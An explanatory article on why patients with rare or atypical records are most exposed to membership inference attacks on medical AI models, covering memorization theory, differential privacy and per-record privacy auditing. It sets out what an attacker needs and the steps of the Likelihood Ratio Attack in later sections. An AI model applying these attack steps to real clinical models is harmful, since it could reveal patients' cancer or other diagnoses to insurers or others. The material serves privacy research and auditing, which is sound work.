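# Why rare and atypical people face the greatest privacy risk from trained AI models

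## How a trained model can reveal who was in its training data

A machine learning model is a program that learns its task from examples, which in medicine are patients' records such as X-rays, blood tests, heart traces and emergency department notes. During training, the program adjusts its parameters (often millions of internal numbers) until its answers fit the examples. A hospital can then run the model without opening the records again, but the records still leave traces in it. Someone who can only submit inputs and read the answers can sometimes work out whether a particular person's record was among the examples. Researchers call an attempt to do this a membership inference attack.

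Some people leave much stronger traces in a trained model than others. A record that resembles almost nothing else in the data can change the model noticeably, while one that resembles thousands of others barely changes it. The people most exposed are therefore often those with rare diseases, unusual bodies or backgrounds that few other contributors share. According to *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (2025), Homer and colleagues gave the first practical demonstration of inferring who was in a dataset in 2008, using genomic data. As one reason to take privacy seriously, Roth's *Differential Privacy and Data Analysis* (2017) notes that the US National Human Genome Research Institute restricted pooled genomic data it had earlier made public.

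### From a probability to a guess about membership

Most diagnostic models are classifiers, which assign a probability to each possible category for an input. Given a chest X-ray, such a model might return a 78% chance of pneumonia. This probability is the model's confidence in that answer, and models are often slightly more confident on records from their training data than on new ones. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack through a thought experiment in which developers train two models that are identical except that only one had the target's record in its training data. The attack succeeds if an outsider who sees only the predictions can reliably tell the two models apart. Modern versions do this with a statistical test on the confidence value.

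How far apart the two models are depends on the record, and the memorization score puts a number on it. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined it for a training procedure $A$, a dataset $D$ and the $i$-th example in it, with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$ (the correct answer):

$$\text{mem}(A,D,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(D)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(D\setminus i)}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

Here $h$ is a model that comes out of training, and $D\setminus i$ is the same dataset without that one example. Training involves chance, for instance in the starting values of the parameters, so the formula compares probabilities over many possible training runs. With invented figures for two X-rays:

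- Unusual X-ray: correct in 95% of runs with it and 15% without it, so the score is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80.
- Ordinary X-ray: correct in 97% of runs with it and 96% without it, so the score is 0.97 − 0.96 = 0.01.

Feldman treats a label as memorized when the score passes a fixed level such as 0.5. An attacker who guesses "member" whenever the model gets the unusual X-ray right will correctly flag 95% of the models trained on it and wrongly flag 15% of those that were not. For the ordinary X-ray, the same rule flags 97% and 96%, which makes it useless. The score counts only right and wrong answers, so it misses differences in confidence. If a model is correct either way, but with 99% confidence when trained on a record and 90% otherwise, the score is zero, but an attacker can still use the difference.

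Memorization is related to overfitting, where a model does much better on its training data than on new data, but they are not the same. Feldman shows that the average memorization score across a dataset equals, in expectation, the gap between training and test accuracy. A gap of two percentage points could mean that two records in every hundred have a score of 1 and the rest have a score of 0. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) also point out in *SoK*, a survey of memorization research, that the gap cannot identify which records a model has memorized. A developer can therefore avoid overfitting by the usual standards and still leave a few people exposed.

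Computing the score directly would mean retraining the model many times without each example, which for 50,000 examples comes to millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found a method that needs less computation. They trained thousands of models, each on a random 70% of the data, and for each example compared the models trained with it to those trained without it, so they could use every run to estimate every example's score. The images with high scores were a mixture of atypical but valid examples and outright oddities, including mislabelled ones.

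### Outliers, small groups and rare diseases

A high score therefore does not show what sort of person the record describes. People discussing privacy and minorities often conflate three distinct properties.

An outlier is a record unlike most others in the training data, so a record can be an outlier in one dataset but not in another. A tilted scan, a metal implant or a typing error in a blood value can make a patient's record an outlier even if the patient belongs to the largest demographic group and has the most common disease. Feldman treats data as a mixture of many subpopulations and points out that these need not match any category a person would recognize, because they depend on how the learning algorithm represents its inputs.

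A group is underrepresented when it supplies a small share of the training records, whether the group is defined by disease, demographics or how a hospital collected its data. Its members are more likely to have records that few others resemble, but there are many exceptions. For example, if 2% of the patients in an X-ray collection speak a minority language, their lungs need not look unusual.

A person with a rare disease does not necessarily have unusual medical data or stand out in the training set. A patient with a rare blood disorder may have a chest X-ray that no radiologist could distinguish from a healthy person's. A specialist clinic's registry for that disorder contains only people who have it, so a typical patient is not an outlier there. Registry patients may be harder to detect in the training data, but detection would harm them more because it would reveal their diagnosis.

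### When membership is itself sensitive

The attacker already has a copy of all or part of the target's record. They learn from the attack that the record was in a particular collection, and the harm depends on what that collection was.

Knolle and colleagues illustrate this with SCORPIO, a model that predicts how well cancer patients will respond to immunotherapy. *Prediction of checkpoint inhibitor immunotherapy efficacy* (Chowell and colleagues, 2025) presents the model, which uses routine blood tests and basic clinical facts such as age, sex and body mass index. According to The Scientist's *An AI-Based Model Could Predict Cancer Immunotherapy Outcomes*, its developers trained it on about 1,600 patients who received immune checkpoint inhibitors, a class of cancer drug, at one New York hospital between 2014 and 2019. Proof that someone's blood panel was in the training data would reveal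 that they had cancer, which a routine panel does not show by itself, because everyone in those data had cancer. Reynolds reports in *Can AI Help Predict Which Cancer Patients Should Be Treated with Immunotherapy?*, written for the US National Cancer Institute, that the team plans a publicly accessible online version.

Membership in the training data is less revealing for a model that predicts hospital admission from the records of some 200,000 people who came to one emergency department in Boston. It shows that someone once visited an emergency room there, which is true of a great many people and embarrassing to few. Knolle and colleagues accept that this kind of inference may be benign. Most cases fall between this one and a model trained on cancer patients. Training data from an addiction programme or a mental health study is closer to the cancer case, because membership can reveal a diagnosis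 even if no column in the table mentions one.

Some researchers think the danger is overstated even for sensitive collections. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) objects that the usual experiment draws members and non-members from the same population. If that population consists of lung cancer patients, learning which of them were in the training data reveals nothing new about anyone's health. This is a fair criticism of what the experiments measure, but the threat remains because a real attacker may start with a person whose health is unknown. That attacker has to distinguish cancer patients in the data from all kinds of people outside it, so a success rate from the standard experiment may not apply.

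*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) raises a second objection: unless the training data cover a whole population, a person can always say that the matching record belonged to somebody else, and if the data do cover everyone, membership is no secret. This argument works well when the attacker knows only a few facts that several people share, such as age and postcode, but less well when the attacker has a complete mammogram or a full blood panel, which hardly anyone else could match.

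The problem of false alarms is harder to get around. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, work through it with a formula for precision, the share of flagged records that really are members:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{p\cdot\text{TPR}}{p\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-p)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

The precision of a membership inference attack is the share of flagged candidates that really were in the training data. It equals $\frac{\text{TPR} \cdot p}{\text{TPR} \cdot p + \text{FPR} \cdot (1-p)}$, where TPR is the share of members that the attack flags, FPR is the share of non-members it flags by mistake, and $p$ is the share of members among the candidates. One early attack, on a collection of small photographs, flagged 99% of members and about 3% of non-members. Its precision is 97% when half the candidates are members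 and 78% when one in ten is. When one in a thousand is, which is closer to the position of someone who idly suspects a neighbour, precision is about 3%.

Jebreel and colleagues applied this and other tests to 13 well-known attacks and found that none was at once reliable, practical to run and successful against an accurate model that did not overfit. They conclude that the threat is weak under realistic conditions. That seems right for the average record, but most of their evidence comes from success rates across whole datasets, mostly of public and harmless data. Those rates are of little use for judging the risk to a rare record on which an attack raises almost no false alarms. They also require near certainty, although an insurer can act on much weaker evidence.

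### What an attacker needs, and whether anyone has done it

In the Technical University of Munich press release *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), Georg Kaissis, a senior researcher on the Knolle study, lists three requirements for an attack. The attacker needs access to the model, for example through a hospital network, and the target's data, perhaps from a cyberattack. The attacker also needs comparable models, trained on the same type of data, that show what confidence to expect.

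None of this requires access to the model's internals. Knolle and colleagues needed only one query about the target, which looks like ordinary use. For two openly available chest X-ray models, they used one existing public model as the comparison, so they didn't need to train a model or use specialized chips. Jebreel and colleagues discount an older attack partly because it needs 32 to 256 extra models. The attacker doesn't always need a complete record either. With emergency department data, attacks were generally less successful when the attacker had only age, sex, main complaints and vital signs, but some patients remained highly exposed.

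The standard attack also requires the attacker to know or guess the correct answer, because it measures the model's confidence in that answer. For an immunotherapy model, the answer is how the patient fared after treatment. An attacker who did not know about the cancer would not know whether the tumour shrank, but could more easily find out whether the patient was still alive. Knolle and colleagues did not attack SCORPIO, and how well an attack on it would work is an open question.

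All the evidence so far comes from researchers testing models, usually ones they trained themselves. There appears to be no publicly documented case of anyone using membership inference against real patients. MITRE, a US non-profit, keeps a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that describes the technique under *Infer Training Data Membership*. PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of the catalogue, rates it "feasible". Another copy, insidejob's *Exfiltration via AI Inference API*, rates the wider category, extracting private information through a model's public interface, as "realized", meaning that real attackers have used it. That category also covers the theft of models themselves, so its rating is not evidence of attacks on patients.

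The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring. A single query among thousands is hard to notice, and the victim might never learn what caused a later harm. Moritz Knolle gives the hypothetical example of a former cancer patient whose insurance premium rises because an insurer has learned that the patient's data was used to train a tumour model. However, a thief who steals a patient's file from a hospital will often find the diagnosis in it and not need the model. The attack is useful mainly when the attacker has a harmless-looking record and wants to learn the sensitive fact behind it.

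### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much any one unit of data can affect what comes out of a computation. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, phrases it as a promise to the person who supplies the data: "you will not be affected, adversely or otherwise," by letting a study use them, whatever other information anybody holds. The formal version, as Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, state it, concerns two neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$, which are the same except that one has a single extra record. A randomized training procedure $A$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $O$ of possible outcomes,

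$$\Pr[A(D)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in O]+\delta$$

In words, any outcome of training with a person's record is almost as likely without it. Epsilon sets how much the two probabilities can differ, and delta allows a small additional difference. At $\varepsilon=0$ no record has any effect, so the model learns nothing. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that delta could in principle allow a catastrophic failure, such as publication of the whole dataset, though the usual methods do not fail in that way.

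The inequality caps memorization for every record, however unusual, which makes the guarantee attractive for outliers. A model that has never seen the unusual X-ray from before gets it right 15% of the time. With $\varepsilon=1$ and a negligible $\delta$, training on it can raise that to at most 0.15 × 2.72, or 41%, so its memorization score falls from 0.80 to at most 0.26. An attacker's odds that somebody was in the data can also rise by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The table assumes that the attacker starts with a one-in-a-thousand suspicion and that $\delta$ is zero.

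| Epsilon | Largest factor on the odds | Highest probability of membership an attacker can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 4 | 55 | 5% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 75% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 96% |

These are upper limits for the best conceivable attacker, and actual attacks usually do much worse. They still show why the choice of epsilon matters so much. Ponomareva and colleagues report that analysts usually keep epsilon below 1 for simple database statistics but accept values up to 10 in deep learning. Experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) mentioned common values ranging from 0.001 to 20, and five of them considered values of 4 or less common or ideal.

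Differential privacy still allows some harms. If a model shows that a certain blood pattern goes with poor survival, an insurer can use that against everyone with the pattern, including people who never gave any data. Differential privacy permits this because the conclusion would have been much the same without any one person's data.

What counts as one record, known as the privacy unit, also matters. In record-level DP, the neighbouring datasets differ by one training example, such as a single X-ray. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines the unit in *event-level privacy* as one event, such as a single transaction or row. In patient-level DP, called user-level DP in the general literature, the datasets differ by everything one patient contributed. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) explains that the narrower unit can fall short because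 one person's records tend to share features, so hiding any single record may leave the person visible through the others.

In medical data, the difference between record-level and patient-level guarantees is large. One mammography dataset that Knolle and colleagues used has 360,159 images from 19,429 women, an average of more than 18 each. For a woman with 18 images, a record-level guarantee of $\varepsilon=1$ (again with $\delta$ at zero) gives a worst-case guarantee of only $\varepsilon=18$ for her as a person, because removing her means removing 18 images and each can add 1 to the total. A developer can truthfully advertise $\varepsilon=1$ even though her own guarantee is $\varepsilon=18$. A patient-level guarantee with the same epsilon is much stronger, but it is harder to achieve without losing accuracy when developers train a neural network with DP-SGD, the standard private training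 method.

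## Why accurate models memorize rare examples

Neural networks typically get 95–100% of their training examples right, Feldman observes, even on tasks where they get only 50–80% of new examples right. Feldman argues that, for many kinds of data, a model has to fit the oddities in its training data to be as accurate as possible. Traditional teaching in machine learning holds instead that fitting every oddity makes a model do worse on new data, so a good training procedure should ignore them. If Feldman is right, developers can't always limit memorization without making models less accurate.

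### The long-tail argument

Feldman models data as a mixture of subpopulations, or kinds. Among chest X-rays, one kind might be ordinary pneumonia in an adult and another pneumonia in a patient with only one lung. A few kinds are common and many are rare, but together the rare ones, called the long tail, make up a sizeable share of all cases. The training procedure starts with no information about how common any kind is.

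A training set drawn from such a mixture has many examples of the common kinds, no examples of many rare kinds, and exactly one example, called a singleton, of some other rare kinds. If nothing else in the data indicates a singleton's label, a model can reliably classify that kind correctly only by memorizing the label.

Whether memorizing a rare example improves accuracy depends on how often examples of its kind will come up again. If the training set has $n$ examples, a kind with frequency $1/n$ will turn up on average once in the next $n$ cases, while a kind with frequency $1/n^2$ will probably not turn up in them. Either kind can appear exactly once in the training set, and nothing in the data then distinguishes them.

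Feldman gives an example with just these two frequencies. With $n=1{,}000$, 500 kinds each account for one case in a thousand and 500,000 kinds each account for one case in a million, so each group makes up half of all cases. On average, the training set will contain about 184 singletons from the more common group and about 500 from the rarer group. Memorizing the 184 lets the model correctly answer 18.4% of future cases, where it would otherwise have to guess. Memorizing the 500 does the same for only 0.05%.

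A procedure that knew the true frequencies could skip those 500 and lose almost nothing. Without the frequencies, every singleton has a roughly 27% chance of belonging to the more common group, so skipping any of them lowers the expected accuracy. The best strategy is to fit all 684, although nearly three quarters of them are almost useless.

### What each unfitted example costs

Feldman's theorem turns this into a bound on the error of any training procedure $A$:

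$$\overline{\text{err}}(A)\ \ge\ \text{opt}+\tau_1\cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{number of singletons that the model gets wrong}]$$

The left side is the expected error on new cases. The term $\text{opt}$ is the lowest error that any procedure could reach with the same amount of data, which can be well above zero because many kinds are missing from the training set altogether. The price of each unfitted singleton is

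$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}_\alpha[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}_\alpha[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a kind and the averages run over all the frequencies that a kind might have. The probability that a kind with frequency $\alpha$ appears exactly once among $n$ examples is $n\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$. So $\tau_1$ is an average of $\alpha$ that gives more weight to frequencies that are likely to produce a singleton. In other words, it is how common one should expect a kind to be after seeing it exactly once. In the example with two frequencies, it comes to about $0.27/n$.

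A model's error is the sum, over all kinds of example, of the chance that a kind comes up times the chance that the model then gets it wrong. For kinds missing from the training set, no procedure can do better than guess the most likely label. Feldman assumes that frequencies and labels are independent, so a kind with one training example comes up with average probability $\tau_1$, whatever its label. Getting it wrong therefore adds $\tau_1$ to the error on average, and the model can't make up for this by doing better on other kinds.

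Feldman works the numbers for Zipf's law, a common description of long tails in which the second most frequent kind is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples:

- The price $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$, so a kind seen once should account for roughly one future case in 106,000. The very rarest kind has a frequency of only about $0.09/n$.
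- About 17% of the training examples, or 8,500, are singletons.
- A model that fits none of them gets up to 0.47 × 0.17, or about 8%, of new cases wrong as a result. With ten equally likely labels, a guess is right one time in ten, which brings the loss down to about 7 percentage points. The best possible procedure already has an error of about 15%.
- With only two labels, guessing is right half the time and the loss is about 4 points, on top of an unavoidable 8.5%.

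This loss of accuracy depends on enough kinds having frequencies near $1/n$. Feldman also proves a converse: if every kind is either common enough to appear many times or far rarer than $1/n$, a model can ignore every singleton and lose almost no accuracy. So a dataset full of one-off records doesn't necessarily require memorization, and the theorem alone can't be used to determine which case applies to a given hospital.

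Even when some labels are wrong, fitting a singleton's recorded label is still the best bet as long as that label is more likely to be right than any alternative. Feldman's bound shrinks in proportion as this margin narrows. Memorizing a mislabelled record that has many similar neighbours can reduce accuracy, because the neighbours' labels are evidence of the mistake.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, object that theories of this type lump valid but unusual records together with errors, and that privacy methods aimed at the errors discard the unusual records too. This is a reasonable complaint about practice, but Feldman's point is that a single example doesn't contain enough information to tell the two apart. Outside information might help. For example, a radiologist who re-reads the one-off scans could remove many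 wrong labels, which would leave the model with fewer useless records to memorize, though the valid rare ones would remain.

### Tests on photographs

No two X-rays are identical, so memorizing one helps a model only if it also changes the model's answers on similar ones. Feldman calls this property coupling and shows that the bound still holds, scaled by the strength of the coupling. A method that copies the label of the nearest stored example has this property whenever examples of the same kind form tight clusters. Feldman gives reasons to expect coupling in deep networks but does not prove it.

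Feldman and Zhang looked for it in 2020. From the same thousands of models that gave them memorization scores, they also estimated the influence of each training example $i$ on each test example $j$:

$$\text{infl}(A,S,i,j)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x'_j)=y'_j]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S\setminus i)}[h(x'_j)=y'_j]$$

Here $S$ is the training set, and $x'_j$ and $y'_j$ are the test example and its correct label. The formula is the same as the memorization score, except that the model predicts the label of a test example instead of the training example. An influence of 0.3 means that including a given training image raises the chance of a right answer on a given test image by 30 percentage points.

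The experiments used the standard image collections MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 categories) and ImageNet (over a million photographs in 1,000 categories). About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6, so the memorized images contributed only slightly more to accuracy than average images.

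The influence results are stronger evidence. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which a training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on a test image of the same category.

| Collection | Pairs found | Test images affected | Share of test set | Affected by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
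| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

They then retrained on CIFAR-100 without the influential training images. Overall test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%, but on the 888 affected test images it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. Those 888 images accounted for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost. Nearly all the benefit of memorizing the influential training images therefore came from better accuracy on a small share of test images that resembled them, as the theory predicts.

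Some of this comes from how people collected the photographs. Influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or from pictures in the same series, and CIFAR-100 has many near-duplicates. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs looked alike without coming from the same series. A medical dataset could have the same problem if one patient's scans were in both the training and test sets.

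More recent work supports the theory only in part. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) tested how suppressing memorization affects accuracy. They gave every training image a second, random label and added a small output layer to predict it. The layer can reliably predict these labels only if the network has kept something specific to each image, so the layer's accuracy measures memorization. To suppress memorization, they penalized the network whenever the layer predicted the random label correctly.

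On ImageNet, the penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, even a small penalty lowered it. Becker and colleagues suggest that memorization helps when a dataset has too few examples of each kind, and they trace part of the CIFAR-100 effect to images that appear in both the training and test sets. The ImageNet result is consistent with Feldman's theorem because the theorem compares procedures with the best possible one, and the network in this experiment was probably far from that. But the result means that developers can sometimes reduce memorization and gain accuracy, so the theorem doesn't justify whatever amount of memorization a particular model has.

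Two papers from 2025 fit the theory better. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* reports that the average memorization score and the share of examples scoring above 0.25 both rose with the number of classes. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* extends the benefit of memorizing a singleton beyond examples of its own kind, because a model that has memorized rare features can do better on new combinations of them. It proves that a model can recover a significant fraction of the rare features, some of which may appear only once in the training data.

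Memorization can also make a model worse. *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, by Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, describes networks that learn a shortcut which works for most examples and then memorize the exceptions. For example, a model might diagnose pneumonia from the type of scanner and memorize the patients for whom that gives the wrong answer. It would then make no errors on its training data, so further training would have nothing to correct. New patients like the exceptions would be misdiagnosed, and the memorized patients' privacy would still be at risk.

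The findings above all concern classifiers. The evidence is mixed for diffusion models, which generate images. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that memorization lasts longest in sparse regions of the data, while *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports that typical examples are memorized first.

### When other data can predict the label

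Feldman's argument depends on labels that the rest of the data cannot predict. The chance that a trained model gets a training example wrong equals the chance that a model trained without that example gets it wrong, minus the example's memorization score. With ten equally likely labels and no other clue, a model trained without the example is wrong 90% of the time, so fitting the example perfectly requires a score of 0.9. If a model trained without the example is right 95% of the time, a perfect fit requires a score of only 0.05.

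Pretraining could therefore weaken the argument a good deal. Many developers now fine-tune a network, which means they take one already trained on a large general collection and adjust it on their own smaller dataset. What the network learned earlier may be enough to predict the label of a record that is the only one of its kind in the smaller dataset.

Feldman and Zhang trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, froze every layer except the last, and retrained only that layer on random subsets of the data. Only 38 training images then had memorization scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. However, the frozen layers had already trained on every image, including those that each subset left out. Feldman and Zhang conclude that most memorization happens in the deeper layers. A developer who measured memorization only in the last layer would miss nearly all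 of it.

Pretraining on different data is a fairer test. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) finds that networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR are consistently harder to attack than networks trained on CIFAR from scratch. However, the fine-tuned networks appear to have had a different architecture, which may explain part of the difference. *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) kept the architecture the same and still found that vulnerability differed between a network trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch and one pretrained on ImageNet.

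CIFAR is a favourable case because it contains everyday objects and animals, and ImageNet has many similar pictures. ImageNet has no labels for lung diseases. Pretraining on it can still supply general visual features that make diseases easier to tell apart, but the model has to learn the link between an unusual pattern and its diagnosis from a patient who has the disease. The objection is therefore strong for conditions that are rare in one hospital's data but well documented elsewhere, and weak for conditions that are rare everywhere.

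Pretraining also doesn't make the fine-tuning records safe. According to *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning leaves a much stronger trace of its data in language models than pretraining does, because its datasets are far smaller and the model often goes through them several times. In a medical model, the patients' records would usually be the fine-tuning data.

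### From labels to whole records

Feldman's theorem shows that accurate models must memorize labels, which contain little information. Recording which of ten diagnoses a patient has takes less than four bits. A model could in principle keep the diagnosis and almost nothing else about the patient.

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, prove that some problems require far more memorization. In one of them, each record is a list of $d$ yes-or-no features, and the task is to name the kind that a new record belongs to. Each kind fixes a small, scattered set of features and leaves the rest to chance, much as a syndrome might fix certain laboratory findings while everything else varies between patients. With many examples of a kind, the fixed features stand out because they are the same in every example. A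 single example doesn't show which features are fixed, so the model has to keep the accidental ones as well.

A partial copy of a singleton does not reliably identify new records of its kind. Suppose that records have 10,000 features and each kind fixes 400 of them. A new record of the same kind matches the singleton on about 5,200 features: the 400 fixed ones and, by chance, half of the other 9,600. An unrelated record matches on about 5,000, give or take 50, so the two are easy to tell apart. If the model kept only 625 of the singleton's features, a new record of the same kind would match on about 325 and an unrelated one on about 312, give or take 12, so many unrelated records would look like members of the kind.

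In the general result, $X$ is the training data, $M$ the trained model and $P$ a complete description of the population that the data came from:

$$I(X;M\mid P)=\Omega(nd)$$

The left side is the number of bits the model reveals about this particular training set to somebody who already knows everything about the population. That person has nothing general left to learn, so these bits are all about the individual records. The right side means that this number is at least a constant fraction of $nd$, the size of the whole dataset. For a second problem, predicting the next symbol in a sequence, they prove that an accurate model must encode a large subset of the records almost completely.

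The theorem is about how much information a model holds, and doesn't guarantee that anyone can extract it. Brown and colleagues therefore trained models on synthetic data of this type and attacked them. Using only queries to the model, they recovered on average more than 97% of the singletons' bits.

The proofs assume that the kinds are independent, which the researchers call a significant simplification for images and language. In medicine, a rare form of pneumonia shares a lot with common forms, so a model can use what it learns from the common forms to recognize the rare one. The result also weakens as the dataset grows. With $N$ equally common kinds and $N$ examples, about 37% of the examples are the only ones of their kind. Once the dataset reaches the order of $N\log N$ examples, probably none are.

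The original theorem covered only kinds with one example. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) studied kinds with several. They assumed that the members of a kind scatter around a centre in a bell-shaped cloud, which is closer to how neural networks represent data than a list of yes-or-no features is. If a kind has $m$ examples, an accurate model must retain on the order of $d/m$ bits of irrelevant detail about them in total, and simple algorithms can get close to that as long as $m$ is no more than about $\sqrt{d}$. Going from one patient to ten therefore cuts the required total to roughly a tenth and the average per patient to roughly a hundredth.

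In Brown and colleagues' yes-or-no problem, the requirement falls much faster, by a factor of about four with each additional example. For the bell-shaped case, Feldman and colleagues conclude that collecting more data is the only way to reduce memorization without losing accuracy. In datasets with many kinds of examples, the rarest kinds account for the most memorization.

### Who benefits and who is exposed

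A singleton in a hospital's data might be the only patient with a particular combination of disease and anatomy. The next patient with that combination benefits most from the record, because the model can't learn the right answer from any other record. For the same reason, the model's answer on the first patient's record depends heavily on whether the record was in the training data, which is what membership inference attacks look for. Brown and colleagues also conclude that, in the settings they study, accurate models must memorize whole records of unique samples from small subpopulations, which are the ones most likely to be sensitive.

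The patient in the training data bears the privacy risk but already has a diagnosis, so the better prediction benefits someone who arrives later. If the first patient withdraws the record, or the developer limits how much of it the model can retain, the later patient gets a worse prediction. Accuracy on Feldman and Zhang's 888 test images fell from 72% to 45%, which gives a sense of how large the loss could be, although a drop measured on photographs may not carry over to diagnoses.

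Memorization exposes many people without helping anyone. In Feldman's two-frequency example, about 500 of the 684 memorized singletons belong to kinds so rare that they will probably never appear again. The model memorizes these records only because nothing in the data distinguishes them from the useful ones.

More records from similar patients would help both groups, because they improve predictions and reduce how much the model must memorize about each person. Patients with a rare disease can sometimes pool their records in an international registry, but this doesn't help a patient who has the only known case of a condition.

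## Measuring each patient's exposure in medical models

Feldman's theory predicts that a few records leave strong traces in an accurate model while most leave almost none. To check this in a medical model, researchers must estimate the effect of each record separately. Most earlier studies of membership inference reported one success rate for a whole dataset, which can look harmless even when an attacker could detect some patients almost every time.

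### Judging a record against its own baseline

The simplest attack uses one cut-off for every record. It guesses that a record is a "member" of the training data if the model's loss on it is below the cut-off. Loss is low when the model gives the correct answer with high confidence. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of this attack on a network trained on half of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The attack was right 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing, but it could reliably identify only non-members. It was always right about the 1% of images with the highest loss, which it guessed were not members. For the 1% with the lowest loss, where its guesses of "member" should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time.

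The lowest losses mostly belong to easy images, which a good model gets right whether or not it trained on them. An exposed record might have a middling loss that would have been far higher if the model had never trained on it. A single cut-off misses such a record because it doesn't account for that difference.

Carlini and colleagues' Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) estimates exactly that, one record at a time:

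1. The attacker trains many reference models on random samples of data similar to the target model's, so that half of them include the target record and half do not.
2. The attacker asks every reference model about the record and notes its confidence $p$ in the correct answer.
3. Because these values bunch up near 0 and 1, the attacker converts each to a logit, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which follows a bell curve fairly closely. The "in" models and the "out" models each give one curve, described by a mean and a variance.
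4. The attacker asks the target model about the record and guesses "member" if the answer is sufficiently more likely under the "in" curve than under the "out" curve.

If the curves are accurate, no other test on the same confidence value can catch more members at the same rate of false alarms. Carlini and colleagues measured how much each part of the method adds on CIFAR-10, allowing one false alarm per 1,000 non-members. A single cut-off for all images caught none of the members. Separate cut-offs for each image caught 1.7%, adding logits and bell curves raised this to 5.6%, and querying the model with several shifted or mirrored copies of each image raised it to 8.4%.

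The method also separates outliers from hard examples, which people easily confuse. Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models and plotted the losses of four images. They treated an image as an outlier if its loss was high on models that had not trained on it, and as hard if its loss was high even on models that had. A blurred X-ray of ordinary pneumonia is hard but not an outlier. The model's predictions for it are uncertain whether or not it was in the training data, so an attacker learns little. A sharp X-ray of a patient with one lung may be an outlier that is easy to fit. In that case, the model misclassifies it without training on it and classifies it correctly with high confidence afterwards, and an attacker can detect that large difference.

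### One number for each record

The two curves also give a measure of how exposed a record is, without attacking any particular model. Knolle and colleagues use the AUC, short for "area under the curve", a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups. Here it is the probability that a random model trained with the record is more confident about it than a random model trained without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. The difference between two bell-curved quantities is itself bell-curved, so the probability has a simple formula:

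$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{in}}-\mu_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\text{in}}+\sigma^2_{\text{out}}}}\right)$$

The $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ terms are the means and variances of the logits, and $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The table gives worked examples for two invented records whose variances are all 1.

| | Typical record | Atypical record |
|---|---|---|
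| Mean logit when trained with it | 3.2 (96% confidence) | 4 (98% confidence) |
| Mean logit when trained without it | 3.0 (95% confidence) | 1 (73% confidence) |
| Record-level AUC | $\Phi(0.2/\sqrt2)=0.56$ | $\Phi(3/\sqrt2)=0.98$ |
| Chance of detection with its own cut-off, at one false alarm per 1,000 | 0.2% | 46% |
| Chance of detection with the typical record's cut-off | 0.2% | 2% |

The last row shows the effect of using one cut-off for every record. To avoid false alarms on typical records, the attacker has to set the cut-off at a logit of about 6.1, which the atypical record rarely reaches even when the model has trained on it. If the attacker instead sets a cut-off for the atypical record using its own "out" curve, the cut-off is only about 4.1.

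Even with an AUC of 0.98, the attacker misses the record more than half the time at this strict false-alarm rate. If the attacker initially thought there was a one-in-a-thousand chance that the record was in the training data, a positive result would be right about a third of the time.

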